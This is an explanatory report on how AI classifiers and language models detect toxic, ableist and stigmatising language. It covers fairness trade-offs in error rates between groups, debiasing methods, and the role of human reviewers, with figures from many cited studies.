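Disabled people and GPT-4 differed most in their toxicity ratings of comments that sounded friendly. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. A platform that relied on a toxicity score would probably leave that comment up, although the people it describes found it extremely harmful.

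Some of this gap comes from how the prompt is worded. When the prompt asked about ableism instead of toxicity, GPT-4, Claude and Llama all gave the ableist comments higher scores than disabled people did. Claude and Llama also overrated the harmless comments, but GPT-4 distinguished the two kinds about as well as disabled people did. Its average scores for them were 5.1 points apart, compared with 4.9 for disabled people. The prompt for an inclusive-language checker should therefore name the kind of wording to look for.

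The toxicity services' low scores may not be misses, because their scales differ from the one people used and an operator could lower the threshold. It is more informative to compare how the services and disabled people ranked the comments. OpenAI's and Azure's services matched disabled people's ranking somewhat better than any of the language models did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.56, against 0.36 to 0.51), and Perspective did about as badly as GPT-4. With only 25 harmless comments, some unrelated to disability, the study can't show how many false flags a lower threshold would cause.

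*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models often flagged "aspie" and "autie", informal words for autistic people, even when the writers were describing themselves. They also failed to flag sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", despite being given 58 examples in which annotators had labelled such language anti-autistic. Counting the second behaviour as an error depends on a disputed view of autism, but the first is harder to defend, because the sentence itself often showed that the writer was autistic.

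*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports the closest test to ordinary inclusive-language checking. The researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write short stories about disabled people at work, and kept generating until at least two of three disabled readers found subtle ableism in each story. GPT-4o and a group of disabled people then separately marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested replacements.

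More than 100 other disabled people compared the two sets of comments, believing that AI had written both. They agreed with about 72% of each set. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's set and 23.4% preferred the human set. Some found GPT-4o's comments clearer but valued the emotional depth of the human comments.

This is encouraging for writing tools, but it provides little evidence about what they miss or how they handle ordinary text, because participants judged only the phrases that someone had marked, and the researchers had picked stories that contained ableism. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the human comments, then edited those summaries. When they had earlier given GPT-4o collections of anti-ableist guidance, its comments were "often inconsistent and overly critical".

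The disabled annotators often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.18 for stories about reduced mobility to 0.40 for those about intellectual and learning disabilities. In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of participants considered that sentence ableist because it praised her for an everyday task. If a writing tool had flagged it, most participants would not have agreed.

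## Can misses and false flags be shared equally between groups?

Misses and false flags usually can't be shared completely equally between groups. When the target wording is more common in text by or about one group, an imperfect detector can't give every group the same recall, false positive rate and precision. Developers have to choose which of these to equalise, and the choice depends on whom each error harms.

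### What a miss costs

A missed phrase in a job advertisement can put off an applicant, and a missed slur remains visible to the person it insults. In a medical note, missed wording may lead to worse care. *Words Matter* describes a 2018 experiment in which Goddu and colleagues gave medical students and doctors in training a description of a patient with sickle cell disease. Those randomly assigned a version with biased wording thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. The biased version called the patient a "sickler", according to *When Words Shape Care* (2026). In another experiment, mental health professionals were more likely to recommend punitive measures for a patient described as a "substance abuser".

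Those decisions were about imaginary patients, but *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of 18,897 real births at two US hospitals. A text classifier found stigmatising language in the notes of 49% of the patients. After adjustment for age, insurance, several health conditions and other factors, these patients had 1.68 times the odds of heavy bleeding after the birth, 1.36 times the odds of a caesarean in a low-risk pregnancy and 1.23 times the odds of chorioamnionitis, an infection around the fetus. Heavy bleeding affected 9.4% of patients overall, so an odds ratio of 1.68 corresponds to about 12% of patients with stigmatising notes and 7% of the others.

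This doesn't show that the notes caused the complications. Staff may have written "poor effort with pushing", one of the study's examples, because a birth was already going badly. The differences between racial groups are also uncertain, because the results seem inconsistent. Among White patients, the odds of a caesarean were 0.37 times as high when notes portrayed the patient as difficult. For Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, the published figures imply odds between 1.1 and 1.3 times as high. Together these should average below 1, but the overall figure is 1.19.

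Biased wording that a model misses can also be copied from one note to the next. Chen and colleagues cite research that found clinicians enter only 18% of hospital progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest. Patients increasingly read their own records. In surveys that Chen and colleagues cite, 10% of patients felt judged or offended by their notes, and 19% said they would avoid future appointments if their doctor used stigmatising language about them.

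*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports stigmatising language in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which doctors' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of stigmatising them or doubting their word. If a detector missed the same share of stigmatising phrases for every group, Black patients would still have more missed phrases in their records.

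### Misses in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian

People can also go unprotected because of the language they use. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) tested four models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. They labelled the comments themselves, agreeing on 94% before discussion, and judged about 51% toxic. Their definition covers insults, threats and harassment of any kind, so the results concern toxicity in general.

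Each model first received only the comment and a description of the task. GPT-4.1, from 2025, wrongly flagged 86 of the 2,200 harmless comments and missed 962 of the 2,300 toxic ones, which gave it a precision of 0.940 but a recall of only 0.582. An operator who looked only at complaints about wrongful flags would think the model worked well.

The researchers then added a short description of the video that the comment responded to:

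| Model | Recall, without → with context | False positive rate, without → with context | Misses avoided | False flags added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% → 69% | 3.9% → 4.8% | 254 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% → 79% | 9.0% → 13.8% | 418 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% → 79% | 15.1% → 21.2% | 331 | 135 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% → 63% | 3.8% → 7.5% | 252 | 82 |

Given context, every model caught more toxic comments but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. For GPT-4.1, the extra catches far outweighed the extra false flags, and its precision barely changed. Context helped the models recognise comments such as "Why did they elect a sick person?" All four missed this one until they learned that it was about a Serbian politician who had struggled in an interview. Context also misled some models. A football fan joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul, and two models called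 this toxic after reading about the match.

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic wrote the descriptions by hand for only 15 videos, which a platform couldn't do for millions. They didn't run the same test on English comments, so although the models missed a lot, we can't tell how much better English speakers would have fared. All four models are now outdated. Better detection might not be enough anyway. A 2021 investigation cited in the paper found that nearly half of the reported toxic posts in Balkan languages stayed online even after Facebook and Twitter had confirmed that they broke the rules.

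### Equal error rates and equal precision

A detector has equal error rates if its recall and false positive rate are the same for every group. It has equal precision if a flag is as likely to be correct for one group as for another. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call equal error rates "equalized odds". They also define a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which requires equal error rates only among people who deserve the better outcome. Here the better outcome is not being flagged, and writers of harmless text deserve it, so equal opportunity would mean an equal false positive rate.

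The groups can be the people who write the text or the people it describes. False flags mostly affect writers and misses mostly affect the people described, so it makes sense to compare false positive rates between groups of writers and recall between the groups described. In medical notes, both errors can harm the patient. Chen and colleagues warn that if a detector too often flags harmless notes about one group, clinicians may start to describe that group's conditions vaguely.

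The two definitions came into conflict over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. When reoffending rates differ like this, a program that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal rates of misses, false flags or both.

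### Why both are rarely possible

Chouldechova's result follows from counting the flags. Suppose a group has *N* passages and a share *p* of them contains the target wording.

- The detector correctly flags recall × *p* × *N* passages.
- For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones, so the number of false flags is recall × *p* × *N* × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.
- The group has (1 − *p*) × *N* harmless passages. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

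false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall, only *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) can differ, and it is larger for the group with the higher prevalence. Suppose that the prevalence is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, and that each group has 1,000 passages:

| What the developer makes equal | Group | Correct flags | False flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
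|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% | 80% |
| | B | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.1% | 80% |
| Both error rates | A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% | 80% |
| | B | 40 | about 48 | 80% | 5.0% | 46% |

If precision and recall are equal across the groups, a harmless passage from group A is nearly five times as likely to be flagged as one from group B. If error rates are equal instead, more than half of the flags on group B are wrong, so a reviewer who trusted all flags equally would make mostly unjustified accusations against that group. In both cases, the detector misses 40 passages in group A and 10 in group B.

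The developer could instead equalise precision and the false positive rate and let recall differ. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 1.1% at 80% precision would reduce its recall from 80% to about 17%. Chouldechova found a similar problem with COMPAS, where matching the two groups' false positive rates at equal precision would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that letting precision differ may be better, at least in some cases.

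For example, human annotators called 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients and 63.7% of those about White patients stigmatising in the medical sentences that Chen and colleagues used. These shares are high because every sentence contained a suspect term. A detector with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.87 for both groups would wrongly flag about 48% of the harmless sentences about Black patients and 34% of those about White patients.

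Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted target passages to have the same average score in both groups, *x*, and harmless passages to have the same average score in both, *y*. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its prevalence:

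*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, so *y* ÷ (1 − *x*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, but the right side changes with prevalence. If the prevalences differ, the conditions can hold only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, meaning the detector makes no mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, so replacing a detector with moderators wouldn't remove the conflict.

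### When the conflict disappears or shrinks

The conflict disappears if prevalence is the same in both groups. Test designers often arrange this, for example by repeating the same hateful and harmless sentences with different groups' names. A detector that is equally precise for every group in such a test can still be less precise for some groups on real posts, where some groups attract more abuse than others.

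A perfect detector would also avoid the conflict, and a nearly perfect one makes it less important. If precision and recall were both 99% in the example above, the false positive rates would be 0.25% for group A and 0.05% for group B. Harmless text from group A would still be nearly five times as likely to be flagged, but few writers in either group would ever get a false flag.

Developers may also accept approximate equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of recall, precision and false positive rate are possible if each may differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found that many combinations were possible, even when the groups' prevalences differed by almost 20 points.

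That five-point tolerance allows large relative differences when error rates are low. In the example, the false positive rate is 5.0% for group A and 1.1% for group B. The 3.9-point gap is within the tolerance, so the rates would count as equal, even though a writer in group A would be about 4.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. For rare errors, a limit on the ratio between the rates would be more informative.

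Bell and colleagues also searched real data on exams, jobs, loans and health for selections of people that met all their fairness conditions. In one task, where the racial groups' prevalences ranged from 49% to 69%, they found suitable selections of several sizes. They found none in a task where the prevalences were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, although this gap was slightly smaller. They also found none when the prevalences were 4% and 11%. Non-inclusive wording is usually rare, so detecting it is more like the low-prevalence cases.

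The search used the correct answers, so it shows only that a fair selection exists, and a trained detector might not find it. Dividing people by several characteristics at once, such as race and sex, usually makes the task harder, because the largest difference in prevalence between groups can grow but not shrink.

### When the difference in prevalence comes from the labels

A difference in prevalence may come from biased measurement. Chouldechova warns about this in the COMPAS data, which record only the reoffending that the authorities discovered. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, that group will seem to reoffend more.

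Data on toxic language can be skewed before anyone labels a post. Harmful content makes up at most 3% of tweets, according to an estimate cited by Garg and colleagues, so researchers search for words or topics associated with abuse. The share of toxic posts they collect depends on that search. In the 2019 Twitter studies, the search and the labelling probably both made African American English look more toxic than it was.

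*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports label counts for several widely used collections. In one, annotators labelled 84% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 26% of those in standard American English. In another, the shares were 98% and 80%.

Suppose a detector had 90% precision and 90% recall for both dialects in the first collection. By the identity above, it would wrongly flag 53% of the harmless tweets in African American English and 3.5% of those in standard English. Its developer could truthfully report equal precision and recall and blame the difference in false flags on prevalence.

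If some of the toxic labels are wrong, the true position is worse. Suppose that a quarter of the "toxic" tweets in African American English were actually harmless, and that the detector flagged these as readily as the others. In 1,000 such tweets:

- Annotators labelled 840 toxic, but only 630 really were. The other 370 were harmless.
- The detector flagged 90% of the 630 toxic tweets, or 567.
- It also flagged 189 of the 210 mislabelled tweets and 84 of the 160 that annotators had correctly called harmless, making 273 false flags.
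- The true false positive rate was 273 ÷ 370, or 74%, and the true precision was 567 ÷ 840, or 68%.

The figure of a quarter is a guess, but not an extreme one. When Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to consider the likely race of a tweet's author, the share of answers that rated the tweet offensive fell by more than a quarter.

Lopsided labels also leave too few harmless examples to measure false positive rates reliably. In the collection where annotators had labelled 98% of the African American English tweets toxic, only about 13 (2.5%) of the 502 tweets in that dialect in Halevy and colleagues' test set counted as harmless. One more false flag would change the measured false positive rate by about eight percentage points. Halevy and colleagues therefore also compared how often a detector flagged each dialect, which doesn't require toxicity labels. That comparison can reveal a large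 gap, but not how much of it is justified.

### Comparing groups at every threshold

Precision and error rates also depend on the threshold, so two operators of the same detector could reach different conclusions about its fairness. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, researchers at Jigsaw proposed three versions of AUC that avoid this. Each one compares a different pair of text sets, where the "subgroup" is text that mentions a particular group and the "background" is everything else:

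| Measure | Toxic text from | Harmless text from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The subgroup | The subgroup | The detector can't tell toxic from harmless text about this group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The subgroup | Harmless text about the group scores too high and is likely to get false flags |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The subgroup | The background | Toxic text about the group scores too low, so misses are likely |

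Suppose a detector gives harmless comments about gay people a score of 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while other harmless comments score 0.1 and other toxic ones 0.5. Subgroup AUC is 1, because the detector scores every toxic comment about gay people higher than every harmless one. BNSP AUC is also 1. But BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment about gay people scores higher than every toxic comment about anything else. Any single threshold low enough to catch the other toxic comments will also flag all the harmless comments about gay people.

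The first version of Perspective had a milder form of this problem. On short template sentences, its subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both "gay" and "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was only 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". Harmless sentences containing "homosexual" therefore scored higher than toxic sentences containing other identity terms more often than not. After Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual". On real comments, the improvement was clearer for short comments than for the whole set, probably because most of the added examples were short.

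These measures can miss a shift in scores that is too small to put harmless text above toxic text. The researchers therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless text about a group with those of other harmless text, and does the same for toxic text. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means neither set tends to score higher. For harmless sentences containing "gay", the gap was still 0.47 in the later version, which means such a sentence scored higher than another harmless sentence about 97% of the time.

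AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so a detector can score equally well on all three AUC measures for groups with very different prevalences. Annotators called 8% of all the human-labelled comments toxic, but 28% of those mentioning gay people. However, the measures depend on reliable labels, and they don't show which threshold an operator should use. They also group texts by who is mentioned, so a researcher testing for dialect bias would have to group the texts by writer instead.

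### Different thresholds for different groups

In the invented example, flagging comments on gay people that score above 0.75 and all others that score above 0.3 would produce no errors. Hardt and colleagues recommend making this kind of adjustment after training, because the developer doesn't have to change the detector. The operator draws a ROC curve for each group and picks the threshold that gives the desired recall or false positive rate.

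Equalising both error rates is harder, because the groups' ROC curves may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing between thresholds at random in fixed proportions. Two identical posts by members of the same group could then receive different verdicts by chance. The group that the detector handles better may also get worse results than it otherwise would. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the operator now loses out when the detector serves one group badly, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group.

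They also argue that hiding people's identity from a system doesn't make it fair. A detector that never receives a writer's race can still respond to spelling and grammar associated with it, as the studies of African American English found. If the detector scores harmless posts in that dialect too high, a separate, higher threshold for the dialect can correct some of the error. But that threshold will also let through more real abuse written in the dialect, and the targets of that abuse may belong to the same community.

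The case against separate thresholds is strongest when scores are calibrated for every group. If each kind of error also does the same harm in every group, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is the same for everyone. Using two thresholds could mean flagging a passage in one group that has a 30% chance of being non-inclusive while ignoring a passage in another that has a 40% chance. This objection doesn't apply when the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, as in the invented example.

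Thresholds based on the writer also require the operator to ask who the writer is, which carries the privacy risks already mentioned, or to guess, which produces new errors. Halevy and colleagues' system bases the guess on dialect. A general classifier screens each tweet first. If it flags one that a dialect model rates as at least 60% likely to be African American English, a second classifier trained on that dialect makes the final decision. The second classifier can remove a flag but never add one, so the system reduces false flags and may increase misses. It does not help Black writers whose posts look like standard English, and someone could imitate the dialect to get a hostile post through.

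Separate thresholds are easier to apply when they depend on the group the text describes. Hospitals already record patients' age, sex and often race, and a job advertisement that asks for a man names the group itself. The operator still needs enough labelled text about each group to choose a threshold. Chen and colleagues found larger differences between patient groups with their fine-tuned detectors than with their prompted ones. But only 56 of their 5,043 sentences were harmless ones about Asian patients. A random test set of 1,000 sentences would contain about 11 of these, so one false flag would change the group's false positive rate by nine percentage points.

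## What reduces false flags without losing real cases?

An operator can always reduce false flags by flagging less. Reducing them without missing more real cases is harder, because the detector has to get better at telling harmless text from non-inclusive or biased wording.

Testing whether a remedy reduces false flags without losing real cases requires comparing recall with and without it at the same false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 non-inclusive sentences and wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless ones. After a change, it catches 70 and wrongly flags 45. Precision has risen from 47% to 61%, but the operator could also have cut the false flags to 45 by raising the old detector's threshold. The change helped only if the old detector would have caught fewer than 70 at that higher threshold.

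Systems that answer only yes or no have no threshold to adjust, so the clearest evidence that a remedy works is that one kind of error falls without the other rising. In the medical studies, training on hard negatives and naming the suspect keyword in the prompt both had this effect. Adding an exception for "First World War" does the same for a word list. Many other remedies reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so it is unclear whether they are improvements.

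### Hiding dialect from a classifier

In 2020, Mengzhou Xia, Anjalie Field and Yulia Tsvetkov tried to stop a classifier from treating African American English as a sign of abuse. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, they used adversarial training, which sets two parts of a model against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive. An adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in African American English. Training works as follows:

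1. Train the encoder and classifier together in the usual way.
2. Train the adversary to recover the dialect from the encoder's numbers.
3. Adjust the encoder and classifier to reduce a combined loss: α × (error on abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 50%).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The second part of the loss is smallest when the adversary does no better than chance. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05 because larger values led to overfitting and values near zero ruined the classifier.

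They trained the model separately on the two Twitter collections from the 2019 dialect studies. They also tested it on 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows how often the model wrongly labelled African American English offensive or abusive:

| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
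| 100,000 tweets | Same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 100,000 tweets | 20,000 assumed harmless | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | 20,000 assumed harmless | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method failed on the smaller collection, where crowdworkers had labelled 97% of the African American English tweets toxic. The test set contained only 49 harmless tweets in that dialect, so the rise in the false-flag rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. When a dialect and a label coincide this closely, it is hard to train a model to ignore the dialect and still predict the label.

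On the larger collection, false flags fell by two or three percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues didn't report how often the model missed abuse in African American English, so the drop may only mean that it flags less text in that dialect, abusive or not. Training also didn't remove all information about dialect from the model. The adversary's accuracy at detecting dialect fell by at most about ten points, and further training made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse.

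### Filtered data, new labels and a second classifier

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried other automatic remedies on the larger collection, using RoBERTa. In one, developers first train a simple model that uses only the suspected shortcut, such as a count of swear words and group names. They then train the main model alongside it, which encourages the main model to rely on other evidence, and discard the simple model afterwards.

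This reduced the rate of false flags from 65% to 45% on harmless tweets that contained swearing. But the published accuracy and F1 imply that the model caught fewer of the toxic tweets in the test, about 4,100 instead of about 4,500. The total number of false flags probably did not fall.

Another method trains the model on only a third of the tweets, those that are hardest to learn, on the theory that easy ones teach it shortcuts. The rate of false flags on African American English fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, and overall F1 rose slightly. Across the whole test set, the scores imply roughly 90 fewer false flags and 50 more missed cases, but a slightly higher threshold for flagging might have had the same effect.

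Changing the labels reduced false flags on the dialect further, to 12.7%. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite each "toxic" African American English tweet in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the new version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English.

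They also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original model flagged 12.6% of Black people's tweets and 7.2% of white people's, a ratio of 1.74. Training on the hardest tweets raised the ratio to 1.84, even though it had reduced false flags on the dialect. Relabelling lowered the ratio to 1.53, so correcting the training data helped more than correcting the model. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the figures don't show how many flags were wrong.

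The equity-based ensemble of the same year sends flagged tweets in African American English to a second classifier, which can remove the flag. Halevy and colleagues tested it on several collections, and on the one with 100,000 tweets it cut the false positive rate for the dialect from 22.9% to 18.3%. That test included only 17 harmless tweets in African American English, so the reduction amounts to less than one tweet.

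On a combined hate speech collection, the false positive rate for the dialect fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful tweets missed rose from 52% to 80%. In a test set of about 610 tweets in the dialect, that would mean about 15 fewer false flags and 13 more missed hateful tweets.

Halevy and colleagues suggest that many of the new misses are corrections of biased labels. They read ten tweets that the ensemble missed in one run and judged that annotators had wrongly labelled five of them toxic. But at least two of the others were attacks on Black people. The general classifier caught both, but the dialect model mistook them for African American English and the second classifier let them through.

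### What replaced retraining

These methods all date from when developers trained their own small classifiers. A platform that prompts a commercial model can't attach an adversary to the model's encoder or filter its training data, but it can change the prompt, give the model examples, or look up relevant material for each post.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on posts from the social network Bluesky. The paper's policy covers sexual images, gore, rudeness, threats and intolerance, so only part of the task resembles checking for non-inclusive language. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements.

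When the prompt contained only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. At a prevalence of 2.7%, flagging fewer posts could raise F1 that much by itself, so the gain doesn't prove that the models judged posts better.

The researchers also replaced the detailed policy with typical examples of each violation and ten safe posts. This table converts their results on about 1,000 random posts into counts, which fit a test with 24 violations:

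| Model | Detailed policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 caught, 13 false flags | 16 caught, 14 false flags |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 caught, 31 false flags | 21 caught, 57 false flags |
| Gemma 4 | 16 caught, 22 false flags | 22 caught, 49 false flags |

Examples made GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 flag more wording, both biased and acceptable. For each additional real case they caught, they raised about four more false flags. That may suit a platform with many reviewers, but it doesn't show that the models got better at telling biased wording from acceptable wording. Gemini 3.5's results hardly changed with examples.

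Results were much worse when the researchers looked up the moderated posts most similar to each new one and used those as examples. The models then flagged too many posts, often as "rude". The lookup found similar violations but no similar harmless posts, because the safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by news media, universities and other organisations. The models therefore had no examples showing how rude posts differed from similar harmless ones.

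Looking up similar past cases can reduce false flags without losing real cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) classifies each new text by a vote among 16 similar cases. On hate content, the method had a precision of 88% and a recall of 90%, compared with 65% for both when a model got the same few examples every time. Both measures improved, so the gain comes from more than a change of threshold. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, look up passages of the written policy instead. They report accuracy comparable to that of leading commercial systems, and the operator can change the policy without retraining.

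Choosing a different model can also help. Llama Guard 4 caught 10 of the 24 Bluesky violations under its own policy, with about 105 false flags. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it caught 12, with about 63 false flags. Llama 4, the general model it was built from, caught 20, with about 47 false flags. *CoPE* (2025) describes a nine-billion-parameter model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. On its developers' own hate speech test, the model had slightly higher precision than Llama Guard 3 (89% against 88%) and much higher recall (93% against 64%). GPT-4o had higher precision than the CoPE model (97%) but lower recall (78%).

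Prompts can also introduce new errors. Chance and Chang found that ShieldGemma's higher F1 on reclaimed slurs came mostly from lower scores for both friendly and hostile uses. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, one model missed more hostility towards immigrants, a group the definition doesn't list. Exempting particular keywords won't remove every false flag. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that models' false flags were linked to whole topics, especially politics.

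Asking the model to reason before it answers can make it miss more real cases when few false flags are allowed. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested how well a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B detected unsafe chatbot requests and answers. Reasoning raised its accuracy, but with the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of only 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

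Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the scores were wrong. For one safe text, a Llama 8B model without the fine-tuning raised its estimate of the chance that the text was unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. No reasonable threshold can remove an error like that. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning recovered most of the benefits of each.

### Explanations from the people concerned

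A model may also miss harmful wording because it lacks information about why a remark hurts. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Indigenous Chakma community in Bangladesh to collect posts they found insensitive but the majority would consider harmless. Such posts are closer to non-inclusive language than the material in most hate speech research. Over a month in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, the contributors supplied 132 examples and explained what was wrong with each, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives.

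The researchers split this material into short passages and converted each into numbers that represent its meaning. When someone submits a post, the system finds the two passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post. GPT-4 then writes feedback in Bengali, in the role of a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector.

One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakma live, that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 flagged nothing hurtful in the post without the passages, but with them it labeled the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. A Chakma expert preferred the second answer. A Hindu expert also found GPT-4's comments on idol worship shallower without the passages. But GPT-4 didn't flag a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post, with or without the passages.

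These two experts reviewed the answers to only ten posts. A statistical test on the full set showed that the passages changed GPT-4's wording, but not whether they improved it. In a separate study, 15 people chose the most useful of the five roles. Their choices differed between ethnic groups but not between religions. That study compared the roles, so it can't show whether the community's explanations made the feedback more useful.

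The test posts also came from the same collection that the system searched, so GPT-4 could receive the post it was judging along with a contributor's explanation of why it was insensitive. Because contributors had objected to every post, the test could not measure false flags. It is unclear whether the system had learned to recognise insensitivity or would object to any mention of idols.

The second possibility would matter to Hindus themselves, because some schools of Hinduism reject idols in worship. A fair test would keep some posts out of the searchable collection and add harmless posts on the same subjects, including arguments within the community.

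### Sending uncertain posts to a person

A detector with two thresholds can flag posts that score above the upper one, pass posts that score below the lower one, and send the rest to a reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that reviewers' time is limited, so the system also has to choose which waiting post they see next. The reviewers' decisions become new training data, so the detector learns little about posts it never sends them.

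Suppose that a platform gets 100,000 posts a day and 1% contain the target wording. At the upper threshold, the detector catches half of those 1,000 posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, making 500 correct flags and 99 false ones without review. At the lower threshold, its recall is 95%, so another 450 target posts go to reviewers. The number of harmless posts that go with them depends on specificity:

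| Specificity at the lower threshold | Posts to review each day | Share that contain the target wording | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,251 | 4% | 85 |
| 95% | 5,301 | 8% | 44 |
| 99% | 1,341 | 34% | 11 |

If each reviewer spends six hours a day reading posts, the platform needs 15 reviewers at 90% specificity, eight at 95% and two at 99%. In every case, 50 target posts score below the lower threshold, so nobody reads them. At 95% specificity, about one in 1,900 posts below that threshold is a miss, so a random check of 1,000 would often find none.

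If the reviewers made no mistakes, this design would pass the test described above, catching 95% of the target posts with only 99 false flags. The design also needs scores that reflect the model's uncertainty, because if a model scores nearly every post close to 0 or 1, as the reasoning model did, few of its mistakes will reach a reviewer.

### Do reviewers correct the detector?

Reviewers who see thousands of harmless posts can uphold many false flags even with a small error rate. A detector with 95% specificity sends them 4,851 harmless posts a day. If they agreed with the detector on one in ten, they would uphold 485 false flags, more than the 450 correct ones.

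In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an AI's suggestion misleads people. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help.

When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both arguments took longer to decide, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

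The participants were members of the public choosing between laws, and professional moderators might do better. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the study can't show whether arguments on both sides reduce false flags. The arguments didn't make people more lenient either. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, but this difference could also be due to chance.

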